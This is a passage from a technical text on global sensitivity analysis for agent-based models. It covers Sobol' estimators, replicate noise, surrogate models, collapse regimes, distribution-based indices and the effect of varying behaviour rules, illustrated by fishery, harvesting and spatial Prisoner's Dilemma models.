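Several formulas estimate the total-order index, and they differ greatly in accuracy. Earlier comparisons were hard to generalise because each used a few test functions and sample sizes chosen by its author. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022) varied these choices at random in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. They tested eight estimators on thousands of randomly assembled functions with 3 to 100 inputs, using about 10 to 1,000 runs, several input distributions, and both random and quasi-random sampling.

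Four estimators, including Jansen's, ranked the inputs well, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings. The median was about 0.35 for three others and about 0.2 for the last. The weaker estimators sometimes produced indices below zero or above one, and in some trials they reversed the true ranking. One of them, a total-order estimator from a 2008 textbook by Saltelli and others, is easy to confuse with the 2010 first-order estimator given above.

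Jansen's estimator was already accurate at 2 to 20 runs per input and ranked inputs almost perfectly from about 40 to 60. Puy, Becker and colleagues had no exact indices for their random functions, so they calculated the "true" values with Jansen's formula and a much larger sample. This might favour Jansen's estimator slightly, but it can hardly explain the gap, since other formulas did about as well. A more important limitation for agent-based models is that the test functions contained no random variation between replicates, so a modeller should not expect 50 runs per input to be enough when two runs at the same setting can give very different results.

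Modellers still choose Jansen's formulas for difficult cases. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses them to compute both indices, citing their numerical stability in strongly nonlinear models.

### Randomness inside the simulation

The derivation so far has assumed that a setting of the inputs determines the output. In an agent-based model the random seed also matters, and the variance has a part that no listed input explains. The same law separates it:

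V(y) = V[E(y | x)] + E[V(y | x)]

Here x stands for all the listed inputs, and the last term is the average variance between replicates. Running each row once with a new seed mixes this noise into the total-order indices. Suppose the worked example has added random noise with a variance of 4/3, equal to the variance from the inputs. Rows of A and Cᵢ then differ in their noise as well as in xᵢ, so the total-order estimate for x₁ tends towards 0.63 instead of 0.25, and an input that the program never uses gets 0.5. The first-order index S₁ falls to 0.125 because the noise doubles the total variance.

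One solution is to run several replicates at each setting and analyse their mean. With 20 replicates, the noise variance falls to 1/15, the unused input gets an index of about 0.05, and x₁ gets 0.29. The dummy input used in screening is useful here too, because its total-order index shows how much noise remains. However, this method takes 20 times as many runs, and the indices describe only the mean outcome. An input that made outcomes more variable without changing their mean would appear to have no effect. The review *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) therefore describes a separate analysis that uses the variance between replicates as the output.

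The alternative is to treat the seed as another input, with its own column in A and B. In the noisy example, the seed then has an index of 0.5, so half the variation between individual runs is due to chance, while T₁ falls to 0.125 and T₂ to 0.375. This works cleanly only because a given seed in the example adds the same noise whatever the other inputs are. In an agent-based model, a slightly different parameter can make one agent take an extra random draw, and every later agent then receives different numbers. Two runs with the same seed then have little in common, and the seed appears to interact with every input that can disturb the sequence. Giving each process in the model its own stream of random numbers reduces this problem, though agents' histories may still diverge.

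*Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) objects that the seed is neither observable nor controllable and that there is no meaningful distance between two seeds. However, the modeller can set the seed in a computer experiment, and a variance decomposition does not need distances. The objection applies more strongly to interpretation, because a large first-order index is normally a reason to measure an input further, and nobody can measure the seed of a real fishery.

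The choice should depend on the claim. The probability of collapse is an average over seeds, so a modeller making a claim about it should use replicates. For a claim about what will happen in one particular fishery, the seed's share is worth reporting because it shows how unpredictable a single history would be even if every input were known.

### Surrogate models

When the simulation is too slow to run at N(k + 2) settings with replicates, the modeller can fit a surrogate model, or emulator, which is a statistical formula that predicts the simulation's output from its inputs. The modeller runs the simulation at perhaps a few hundred settings, fits the surrogate to the results, and computes the indices from the surrogate, which can make a million predictions quickly.

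A Gaussian process is a common choice. It assumes that the outputs at any set of settings have a joint normal distribution, with outputs at nearby settings more strongly correlated. Its prediction at a new setting x is

m*(x) = m(x) + c(x, X) [c(X, X) + τ²I]⁻¹ [y − m(X)]

where X contains the settings already run, y their outputs, m a simple trend, c the covariance between settings, τ² the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix. The prediction starts from the trend and adjusts it according to how far the runs at similar settings lay above or below it. The Gaussian process also provides a variance for each prediction, which grows with distance from the existing runs.

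Since the noise in an agent-based model can vary with the inputs, τ² should too. Kimpton and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. With many replicates at each setting, the modeller can calculate the variance at each setting and fit a second Gaussian process to the logarithms of these variances, which keeps the predicted variances positive. With few replicates, it is better to estimate the noise and the mean together, as they did for their model of wolves and sheep.

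Polynomial chaos, which is unrelated to chaotic behaviour, approximates the output by a weighted sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under the chosen input distributions. If each polynomial has a variance of one, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared weights (excluding the constant), and the modeller can calculate the indices from the weights without further sampling. For the worked example, the polynomials are √3x₁ and 3x₂x₃, with weights of 1/√3 and 1. The squared weights are therefore 1/3 and 1, which give the same shares as before, 0.25 and 0.75. The number of weights grows quickly with the number of inputs. A full expansion up to the third degree has 20 terms for three inputs and 455 for 12, so a simple fit needs at least that many settings.

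The indices describe the surrogate, so they are only as good as its fit. A modeller who fitted a straight-line surrogate to the worked example would get y ≈ x₁ and conclude that x₁ had an index of 1 and the other inputs had none, the same mistake as in the one-factor-at-a-time analysis. The standard check is to run the simulation at new settings and calculate

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the surrogate's prediction and ȳ the mean output in this test set. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and the straight line scores about 0.25. Checking against the runs used for fitting proves little, since a Gaussian process without a noise term passes exactly through all of them.

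Noise complicates this check as well. If half the variance in single runs comes from chance, even a perfect prediction of the mean scores only 0.5, so the test settings need enough replicates to make their averages reliable. Kimpton and colleagues found that adding runs reduced their normalised prediction error on a test set by 0.162. This shows that the surrogate improved, but not that the remaining error was small. The surrogate's 95% prediction intervals should also contain about 95% of the test results.

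A surrogate can have a good overall score and still be seriously wrong in one part of the input space. In the fishery where all boats fish at once, a smooth surrogate will tend to replace the sudden collapse above ten boats with a gradual decline. Plotting the test errors against each input can reveal the problem. The modeller can then run the simulation at more settings on both sides of the threshold, or fit a separate surrogate to each side.

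## When variance shares mislead: a harvesting model

Variance-based indices are useful only if the variance of the output reflects the differences that matter for the claim, and in a model that can collapse, it may not. Guus ten Broeke, George van Voorn and Arend Ligtenberg (2016) demonstrated this in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?* by applying three methods to one small model.

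### A population that can die out

The agents live on a grid of 33 by 33 sites, where a renewable resource grows and spreads to neighbouring sites. At each step, an agent estimates the amount of resource on its own site and the four adjoining ones, and then harvests, moves or waits. Agents use energy to harvest, move and stay alive. They tend to die when they have little energy and to split in two when they have plenty. The offspring inherit their parent's tendencies to harvest and move, with small random changes.

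The model has 15 inputs, including the growth rate of the resource, the maximum amount a site can hold, the energy used in harvesting, and a diffusion coefficient D that determines how quickly the resource spreads. The output is the number of agents, averaged over steps 500 to 1,000 to smooth out oscillations.

Ten Broeke and colleagues ran 10,000 replicates at each of several values of D. At D = 0.05, the results were roughly normally distributed. At D = 0.15, they split between extinction and populations of around 100 agents, so the mean of the replicates describes neither outcome.

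### Three analyses of the same model

In the one-factor-at-a-time analysis, ten Broeke and colleagues ran the model at 11 values of each input, spread over a wide range, with ten replicates at each value, for a total of 1,650 runs. For 11 of the 15 inputs, the plotted results showed a tipping point at which the population died out.

The runs also helped explain why. With D at zero, the resource cannot spread back to sites that agents have emptied, and the population collapses. As D rises, the number of agents oscillates more widely, and somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15 the swings start to reach zero in some replicates. The paper states that extinction is certain for D ≤ 0.175, but this appears to be a misprint for D ≥ 0.175, since the population can survive at the default value of 0.1.

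For the regression analysis, ten Broeke and colleagues drew 1,000 settings at random, ran each five times, and fitted a formula that predicts the number of agents from the inputs. A linear formula explained 45.5% of the variance according to the paper's tables (43.9% according to its text). Adding curved terms and interactions raised this to 70.0%, but the formula then had 606 coefficients and didn't help in understanding the model. The 70.0% also exaggerates the fit unless they corrected it for the number of coefficients, because 606 coefficients fitted to 1,000 settings would explain about 61% of the variance in pure noise.

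The linear formula could also mislead about individual inputs. The maximum resource per site had the largest coefficient, and it was positive, which suggests that richer sites support more agents. The one-factor-at-a-time plots showed that this holds only up to a point, beyond which richer sites destabilise the population and it collapses.

The variance-based (Sobol') analysis took 17,000 runs. The first-order indices added up to 0.46, so interactions accounted for more than half the variance. The maximum resource per site and the maximum harvest per step clearly mattered, but many of the confidence intervals were wide, and some included negative values. The energy cost of harvesting also appeared influential. The one-factor-at-a-time plots had already shown that it both caused collapses and changed the size of surviving populations, but the index could not distinguish these effects from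 each other or from an effect on only a few extreme results.

### Why a few settings dominate the variance

Many of the 1,000 random settings ended with no agents, while a few ended with between 1,000 and 3,000. The 14 settings with the most agents accounted for 25% of the variance, and the top 61 accounted for 50%, because variance squares each result's distance from the mean. If the mean is 100, a setting that ends with 2,000 agents contributes 1,900², or 3.61 million, which is 361 times as much as one that ends with none (100², or 10,000).

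A simple example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose input a alone decides whether the population dies out, which happens half the time. If the population survives, input b decides its size, which is 50 agents with probability 0.9 and 2,000 with probability 0.1. The first-order index is 0.08 for a and 0.46 for b. A modeller who wanted to prevent extinction and chose to measure b because of its larger index would learn nothing about extinction.

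The outliers also hid the effects of chance. Differences between replicates accounted for only 0.88% of the variance across the random settings, yet at D = 0.15 the population's survival depends on chance alone. A small noise share across the whole input space therefore does not guarantee predictable outcomes at the setting a modeller cares about.

The results also depended on the chosen parameter ranges. When the initial number of agents varied from 0 to 1,000, as in the one-factor-at-a-time analysis, the population died out in almost 90% of random runs. Ten Broeke and colleagues reduced the upper limit to 400 for the global analyses so that enough populations survived.

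### Whether to start locally or globally

Ten Broeke and colleagues recommend starting with a one-factor-at-a-time analysis, especially when the aim is to understand how a model produces its patterns. It took about a tenth as many runs as the Sobol' method and revealed the tipping points. Needing fewer runs matters because, as *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) observes, modellers often omit sensitivity analysis, or do only part of it, when simulations take a lot of computing time.

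Saltelli and colleagues made a geometrical argument against this advice. With 15 inputs, the one-factor-at-a-time runs all lie inside a sphere that fills about 0.001% of the input space. The 11 tipping points lie on lines through a single default setting, and they may move or disappear when the other inputs change. Ten Broeke and colleagues themselves found the extreme populations only by sampling all the inputs together.

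Their evidence counts against variance as a summary more than against global sampling. A histogram of the results from the 1,000 random settings would have shown both the collapses and the outliers before anyone calculated an index. It is sensible to take a modest random sample as well as the one-factor-at-a-time plots, and look at both before deciding on an index.

Ligmann-Zielinska, Siebers and colleagues (2020) argue in *‘One Size Does Not Fit All’* that the choice of method depends on the model's purpose. Simple methods may be enough for an abstract model intended to improve understanding, while a detailed model that informs policy may need more sophisticated ones. They still recommend routinely using global methods, and call them "mandatory" for anyone who wants to recognise all the sensitivities. A one-factor-at-a-time analysis is therefore a reasonable place to start, but a poor basis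 for claiming that a result is robust.

### Separating collapse from population size

If a histogram has a spike at zero or two separate peaks, the modeller should analyse collapse as a separate output. This output is 1 if the population collapses and 0 if it survives, so no run can be an outlier. In the example with inputs a and b, the first-order index of a for this output is 1 and that of b is 0. The modeller can then study population size in the surviving runs alone.

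The same group later did this for the harvesting model. They trained a classifier, a statistical model that predicts which settings lead to extinction, and measured each input's influence on survival by

Sₚ = max P(survival | xₚ) − min P(survival | xₚ)

where the maximum and minimum are over the values of input xₚ, with the other inputs varying. Only 243 of 1,000 random test settings kept a population alive. The energy cost of harvesting had the highest Sₚ, at 0.47, so changing it could shift the probability of survival by 47 percentage points. This answered the question that the earlier Sobol' analysis had left open. The growth rate of the resource had little effect on survival but the largest effect on the size of surviving populations.

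The measure averages over the other inputs, so an input that prevents collapse in some settings and causes it in others could score zero. The classifier made some mistakes, with an accuracy score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

The group's analysis of a Philippine tuna fishery shows why local plots are still useful. Across the whole input space, the rate at which fish spread had only a minor effect on the fishery's survival, but an earlier one-factor-at-a-time analysis had found that changing this rate could make the fishery disappear. A manager whose fishery is close to such a tipping point would need to know about it, even if it is rare in the rest of the input space.

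### Mapping regions to regimes

To use an indicator output, the modeller must know which outcomes to distinguish. If scatterplots show abrupt changes, or the model behaves in several qualitatively different ways, it is more useful to map which regions of the input space produce each kind of behaviour, or regime. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that variance-based indices alone cannot reveal the boundaries between regimes.

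A decision tree is a simple way to draw such a map. It repeatedly splits the runs at whichever threshold on a single input best separates the outcomes. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) applies one to 3,250 runs of an ecological model in which most populations of bandicoots, a small marsupial, die out. In the tree, the main tipping point was at about 31% of the land open to hunting, with extinction above it. A later stage used variance-based indices with 13,000 runs and found that interactions caused most of the variance, particularly the interaction between the energy bandicoots gain from food and the amount of grassland.

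A decision tree splits on one input at a time, so it can make a sloping boundary look like a fixed threshold. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes a sloping boundary in a model where agents move according to how intolerant they are. The level of intolerance that triggers a large-scale shift depends heavily on population density, so a single threshold would be wrong at most densities.

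If the modeller does not know what regimes to expect, a clustering algorithm can group similar outputs. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, tested this on a model of a tumour spheroid, a ball of cancer cells grown in a laboratory. They varied ten inputs, summarised each run by its cell counts over time, and sorted the runs into four clusters. They then tested whether each input's values differed between clusters. This identified four influential inputs, including the nutrient level below which cells stop dividing and the level below which they die. The same four had the largest total-order indices, from 0.07 to 0.77, while no other input exceeded 0.03.

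This agreement is reassuring, but the clusters should be interpreted cautiously. The algorithm returns as many groups as the modeller requests, even if the outputs vary smoothly, and Rohr and Nardini's four clusters look like a gradual progression from spheroids with a large dead core to those with a small one. Rohr and Nardini also varied only two inputs at a time in their 54,450 runs, so they could not detect interactions among three or more.

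### Comparing whole distributions

Some outputs are too skewed for variance to be a good summary but have no obvious regimes. An input may also change how widely the results spread without changing their mean. In either case, the modeller can compare the whole distribution of the output with its distribution when one input is fixed. The delta index, which *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) compares with variance-based measures, is

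δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy ]

where f(y) is the probability density of the output and f(y | xᵢ) is its density when xᵢ is known. The integral measures the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages it over the values of xᵢ. An input unrelated to the output has a δ of zero.

Optimal transport, another way to compare the two distributions, treats them as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to reshape one into the other. *gsaot* (2025), which describes a program for these calculations, explains that when work is measured by squared distance, part of the resulting index equals half the first-order variance index. Another part captures changes in spread. *Which modelling choices shape your interpolation map?* (2026) uses optimal transport to measure how choices in mapping groundwater pollution affect the scores of the resulting maps.

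These methods can disagree sharply. Here are the indices for the earlier example, in which a decides whether the population dies out and b decides the size of a surviving one:

| Index | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, number of agents | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Total-order, number of agents | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| First-order, collapse indicator | 1 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Optimal transport, squared distance | 0.53 | 0.92 |

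Delta ranks a first because it depends on how much probability shifts, not how far. Optimal transport still ranks b first because the squared distance gives the populations of 2,000 very large weight. An index based on the whole distribution therefore does not necessarily solve a problem with outliers. However, delta would give a shift from 100 agents to 101 the same weight as a shift from 100 to zero, so it is better suited to claims about whether outcomes change than to claims about how much.

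Delta also requires estimating the density, which is awkward when many runs end at exactly zero. The PAWN index avoids this by comparing cumulative distributions, which give the share of runs at or below each value. *Integrating Global Sensitivity Approaches to Deconstruct Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities* (Magliocca, McConnell and Walls, 2018) combines PAWN with variance-based indices and points out that PAWN can also focus on one part of the distribution, such as rare but severe outcomes.

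### Following sensitivity through time and space

If the ranking of inputs changes with the step at which the output is measured, a single index is not enough. Modellers usually calculate the indices at every step instead. Magliocca and colleagues did this for a model of housing development on 6,400 one-acre cells of coastal land over 20 years. Several outputs were sensitive to the frequency of storms, while the influence of some other inputs rose and fell in cycles. They fixed the other sources of randomness with one seed, so their analysis does not show whether the cycles would recur with a different seed.

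Time-varying indices are easy to misread because each is a share of the variance at a single time step. An input's index can rise simply because the other inputs contribute less variance than before. Plotting the total variance alongside the indices prevents this mistake.

Automatic differentiation takes much less computation. It computes the derivative of the output with respect to each input from the program's own calculations, and *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) uses it to follow these sensitivities through time. But a derivative describes only the effect of small changes around one setting, so it can miss a tipping point further along an input's range.

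Spatial indices are appropriate when a total might hide opposite changes in different places. If frequent storms move 100 houses from the coast to inland sites, the total stays the same and its index is zero, even though both areas have changed. Magliocca and colleagues calculated indices for separate zones as well as for the whole landscape and found that the sensitivities differed.

When the claim concerns the whole course of a run, or differences between agents, separate sensitivity indices for every step and agent quickly become unmanageable. In *Trajectory-based global sensitivity analysis in multiscale models*, Bazyleva, Garibay and Roy (2024) reduce each run's trajectories to a few coordinates using Grassmannian diffusion maps, which represent a run by its main directions of variation and place runs with similar directions close together. They then fit a polynomial chaos surrogate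 to the coordinates, from which they calculate the indices. The method works for individual agents or the entire population.

The coordinates are harder to interpret than a number of agents or houses. They record directions rather than amounts, so two runs that differ only in scale can look identical. A modeller who cares about population size should therefore also calculate an ordinary sensitivity index for it.

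### Inputs that depend on one another

Removing the collapsed runs can leave the inputs correlated even if the modeller drew them independently, and variance-based indices assume independent inputs. In the harvesting model, for example, the cost of harvesting and the efficiency with which agents turned resource into energy were positively correlated among the settings where populations survived, presumably because agents could survive a high cost only if they were efficient.

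Shapley effects, which come from a method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, are designed for such cases. The modeller imagines learning the inputs one by one and records how much more of the variance each new input explains. The Shapley effect of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders:

Shᵢ = average of [t(P ∪ {i}) − t(P)]

where P is the set of inputs learned before i, and t(P) is the share of variance that knowing them would remove. The effects are never negative and always add up to one. In the earlier worked example, y = x₁ + 3x₂x₃ with independent inputs, they are 0.25 for x₁ and 0.375 each for x₂ and x₃, which share their interaction equally.

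However, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) objects that Shapley effects can give credit to an input that the model does not use. If y = x₁ and an unused input x₂ always has the same value as x₁, each receives 0.5. This may be acceptable to a modeller deciding what to measure, since measuring x₂ would reveal x₁, but it misleads one who wants to know what drives the program. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) adds that Shapley effects cannot distinguish interactions from dependence between inputs.

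They can also require a lot of computation. Fifteen inputs have 32,768 subsets, and estimating t(P) requires drawing the remaining inputs from their distribution given those in P, which can be difficult. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) proposes a new sampling method for this purpose.

A different kind of dependence arises when an input exists only if another has a particular value. In a farm model, the size of the third dose of fertiliser has no meaning if the farmer applies only two. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026) argue that a standard variance-based analysis is ill-posed here because the modeller has to invent values for missing inputs. They instead measured how strongly similarities between farming schedules matched similarities between outcomes,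 treating two schedules that both omitted an operation as identical in that respect.

Across 5,000 schedules for growing wheat, the third dose accounted for 8.7% of the dependence between inputs and yield, less than either of the other doses, but only a quarter of the schedules included it. After adjusting for how often farmers applied each dose, Pianet and colleagues put the third dose's share at 28.0%, the highest of the three. The unadjusted share describes the dose's importance across all schedules, while the adjusted share describes its importance when farmers use it. The adjustment divides by the square of the frequency, so for the third dose it multiplies any estimation error by 16.

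Despite the paper's title, Pianet and colleagues bypassed the farmers' decision rules in this experiment and specified the dates and amounts directly. Their results show which farming operations affect the crop but cannot show whether a different rule for choosing those operations would change the outcome.

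## Changing the behaviour rules

A sensitivity analysis of parameters leaves the behaviour rules unchanged. In the fishery model, a modeller can vary the share of the fish that each boat catches from 2% to 10%, but in every run each boat still catches a fixed share. No value of that parameter makes captains copy whoever caught most last round, so even an analysis of the whole range can't show what imitation would do. To test the rule, the modeller needs structural variation, which means replacing a rule or another part of the model's design.

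Modellers can sometimes replace a choice between two rules with a numerical parameter by writing a more general rule that includes both. For example, if a share p of the N agents acts at each moment, they all act at once when p = 1 and one at a time when p = 1/N. This works only if the intermediate values have a clear meaning. "Half imitation" in the fishery could mean any of three further rules, which may produce different results: each captain imitates on half of all days, half the captains always imitate, or every captain averages the two catches.

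Grimm, Berger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theory for and from agent-based modelling* that systematically comparing decision rules within one model could help to develop theories of behaviour, but that modellers rarely do this. More often, they borrow an established theory of decision-making so that they have less of the model to justify. Grimm and colleagues also report the criticism that this borrowing can hide a lack of knowledge and data.

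### Comparing rules fairly

The modeller begins by listing defensible alternatives to each rule, meaning ones that somebody could support with evidence such as an experiment, interviews with the people concerned, or use in another model of the same system. For pricing algorithms, the alternatives would include other learning rules. Including a rule that nobody would propose proves little, because almost any result disappears if the agents behave strangely enough.

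Reproducing the original result before changing anything is sensible, since otherwise a difference may come from a mistake in the new program. The modeller then replaces one rule and keeps everything else the same. If the modeller changes the rule and the update order together, it is unclear which change affected the result.

However, the parameters usually need new values when the rule changes. In the earlier fishery, where the stock doubles between rounds up to a maximum of 100, it collapses after 14 rounds if 12 boats fish at once and each catches 5% of it. An alternative rule is that each boat catches a fixed number of fish. With four fish per boat, the fleet takes 48, the remaining 52 double back to the maximum, and the fishery never collapses. This doesn't show that fixed catches are safer, because the first catch has also fallen from 60 fish to 48. Re-tuning the new rule to five fish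 per boat makes the first catch the same under both rules. The stock then falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and the fleet catches all the remaining fish in the third round, much sooner than under the percentage rule.

The modeller should re-tune each rule to the same observable target, such as the recorded catch in the first year, and put the same effort into each, because an author's own rule has often been adjusted for months while the alternative is tested only briefly at its default values. The target should not be the output under test. If the modeller tuned every rule until the stock collapsed after 14 rounds, they would all produce that collapse because of the tuning, so the match would not show that the result is robust. The modeller should also report when no parameter values allow a rule to match the target, because this is evidence against the rule.

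The last step is to vary the alternative rules together with the parameters, so that each alternative runs over the full range of the other inputs. Comparing rules at a single parameter setting is a one-factor-at-a-time analysis and has the same weaknesses. Four rules with three versions each make 81 models, but the modeller doesn't have to run a separate sensitivity analysis on each one. The choice of version for each rule can be an input like any other, drawn at random for each run.

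### Rules as inputs in a variance decomposition

Variance-based indices can be derived for any input that the modeller can hold fixed while averaging over the others. This is as easy for a choice between two behaviour rules as for a numerical input such as a growth rate.

Suppose that under rule A the collapse rate is x, and under rule B it is 1 − x, where x is uniform on [0, 1] and the two rules are equally likely. If somebody learns x, the expected collapse rate is

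½x + ½(1 − x) = ½

whatever x is, so the first-order index of x is zero. If somebody learns the rule instead, the expected rate is again ½, because x averages ½ and so does 1 − x. The first-order index of the rule is therefore also zero. The interaction between the two accounts for 100% of the variance, and both total-order indices are 1.

Separate studies of rule A and rule B would each give x a first-order index of 1, which would be correct for that rule. But one would show that lowering x prevents collapse, and the other that raising it does. The zeros in the combined analysis mean only that, on average, knowing x doesn't help predict the outcome without knowing which rule the agents follow.

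To estimate the indices from runs, the modeller adds a column for the rule to the matrices A and B described earlier and proceeds as usual. With two equally likely rules, half the swaps replace a rule with itself and add nothing to the rule's total-order index, so it is often better to run every rule at every setting. At x = 0.9, for example, the two rules give collapse rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the variance between them is 0.16. The rule's total-order index is the average of these variances across all settings, divided by the total variance of the output. If one rule has a parameter that the others lack, such as the length of an agent's memory, the modeller can treat the rule and that parameter as one group.

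The analysis also requires a probability for each rule, and these weights affect the answer. If rule A has probability w, the first-order index of x in the example is

Sₓ = (2w − 1)²

which is zero when w is 0.5 but 0.64 when w is 0.9. The simulation is the same in both cases. The weights are supposed to express how plausible the modeller finds each rule, but equal weights usually mean only that the modeller had no basis for choosing. They can also hide a choice. A modeller who lists rule A, three slightly different versions of it, and rule B, and weights all five equally, has given A and its near-copies a weight of 0.8, which raises the index of x from zero to 0.36.

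A weight of one-half means that all the agents follow rule A in half of the runs, not that half the agents follow it in each run. A mixed population is a different model, and its collapse rate need not lie between those of the two single-rule models.

Any rule missing from the list has a weight of zero. Suppose the modeller adds a rule C under which the fishery always collapses, and gives all three rules equal weight. The first-order index for the choice of rule then rises from zero to 0.5. People might follow any number of rules, so the list is never complete, and a small index shows only that the listed rules behave alike. Choosing a range for a growth rate also takes judgement, but a modeller can at least argue that the true value lies between two limits, which is not possible for rules. Modellers should therefore publish the result under each rule as well as the pooled indices, so that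 readers can apply their own weights or look for the worst case.

### Cooperation on a grid

One of the longest disputes over an agent-based result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player a higher score whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1992, the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May proposed that cooperation could survive among players with no memory if they interacted only with their neighbours.

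Szabó and Fáth (2007) describe the design in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Each player occupies one square of a grid. A cooperator earns 1 from every cooperating neighbour, a defector earns b (the temptation, which is greater than 1) from every cooperating neighbour, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Cooperators and defectors therefore do equally well against a defector, which makes this a slightly weakened version of the game. In each round, everyone plays all eight neighbours and, in some versions, their own strategy too. Everyone then simultaneously copies the strategy of whoever earned the most in their neighbourhood, themselves included.

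In a large population where everybody meets everybody, defection takes over, but on the grid cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns. The textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* reports that when b is 1.85 and players also play themselves, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 from most starting positions. It lists four assumptions to vary: the absence of noise, self-play, simultaneous updating and the zero payoff when two defectors meet.

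In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected to the simultaneous updating, arguing that social systems seldom have a global clock that makes everybody act at once. They started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced one of Nowak and May's symmetrical patterns after 217 generations. When they updated at most one player at a time, keeping the average number of updates per generation the same, everybody was defecting within about a hundred generations. This happened whenever the starting position contained at least one defector.

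The payoffs at b = 1.85 help explain the difference. On a straight boundary between cooperators and defectors, each defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 1.85 = 5.55. The cooperators facing it earn 6, counting the game with themselves, so it switches to cooperation. If all the defectors along the boundary switch at once, the boundary stays straight and cooperation advances by a row. If just one switches, the defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours and earn 7.40. The most that any cooperator near them earns is 7, so these defectors don't switch. The new cooperator earns 4, and at its next turn it copies one of these defectors and defects again.

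Defectors can still advance at corners. A defector at the corner of a block has five cooperating neighbours and earns 9.25, while a cooperator can earn at most 9. Defection can therefore spread without simultaneous moves, which cooperation needs to advance along a straight boundary.

Huberman and Glance also tried a version in which players moved one at a time but reacted to old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) describes a study by Grilo and Correia in which small changes in the share of players who update together sometimes caused abrupt changes in cooperation. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) also lets a fixed share of the players update at each moment, on the grounds that it is hard to say whether simultaneous or sequential updating is more natural. A modeller who tested only fully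 simultaneous and fully sequential updating would not learn where between them cooperation changes.

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, defended their result in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994). They reported that cooperators and defectors also coexist when players stand at random positions instead of on a regular grid, when chance helps decide who takes over a square, and when time is continuous. Huberman and Glance had shown that one change removed cooperation in one version of the game, which cannot establish how often it would do so in others. The defence covered more versions, but a list of cases in which cooperation survives does not show how much of the possible range they cover.

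### Crossing the rules with the games

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, addressed both problems by systematically combining the assumptions. They fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0. They then varied T, what a defector earns from a cooperator, from 0 to 2, and S, what a cooperator earns from a defector, from −1 to 1. Steps of 0.05 gave 1,681 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt (where it is best to cooperate if the other player does) and the Snowdrift game (where it is best to do the opposite of the other player). For each game, they ran 100 replicates with 10,000 players.

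They repeated this for several kinds of network, for simultaneous and sequential updating, and for different rules of imitation. Four of the rules were:

| Rule | What a player does |
|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation (Nowak and May's rule) | Copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, if it is higher than the player's own |
| Replicator | Picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference |
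| Multiple replicator | Compares itself with all its neighbours in this way, which makes a change more likely |
| Moran | Chooses among its neighbours and itself, with better-paid players more likely to be chosen |

The timing of updates mattered less than Huberman and Glance's experiment had suggested. Under the replicator and multiple replicator rules, simultaneous and sequential updating gave very similar results, and even the runs followed similar courses once the time scales matched. Some differences appeared under the Moran rule. Under unconditional imitation, the only important differences were in a small group of games with a high temptation, which, according to Roca and colleagues, includes the game Huberman and Glance studied.

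The imitation rule mattered much more. On grids with six or eight neighbours, unconditional imitation produced substantial cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nearly all of it disappeared under the other rules. Nowak and May were largely right about the timing, but their result depended on the imitation rule, which neither side had made central to the dispute. In the Stag Hunt, the grid encouraged cooperation under every rule, though only weakly under the Moran rule.

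"Disappeared" applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma as a whole. Nowak and May's payoffs lie at its very edge, next to the Snowdrift game, and some cooperation can survive there under other rules. Szabó and Fáth describe a rule in which a player compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(U − U′) / K])

where U is the player's own payoff, U′ is the neighbour's, and K is the amount of noise in the decision. On a grid with four neighbours and K at 0.4, cooperators survive until b reaches about 1.07. With b at 1.03, they survive only if K is between about 0.08 and 1.15. A modeller who tried this rule with K fixed at 0.05 would conclude that it eliminates cooperation, although a moderate amount of noise preserves it. An alternative rule therefore needs a search over its own parameters before anybody rejects it.

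The same review also illustrates why it is important to change one thing at a time. To show the effect of timing, Szabó and Fáth plot the level of cooperation under simultaneous and sequential updating, and cooperation ends at a much lower temptation when updating is sequential. But the simultaneous players copy their best neighbour, while the sequential players use the noisy comparison with a random neighbour. The plot therefore cannot separate the effect of timing from that of the imitation rule, and Roca and colleagues' results suggest that the rule explains much of the difference.

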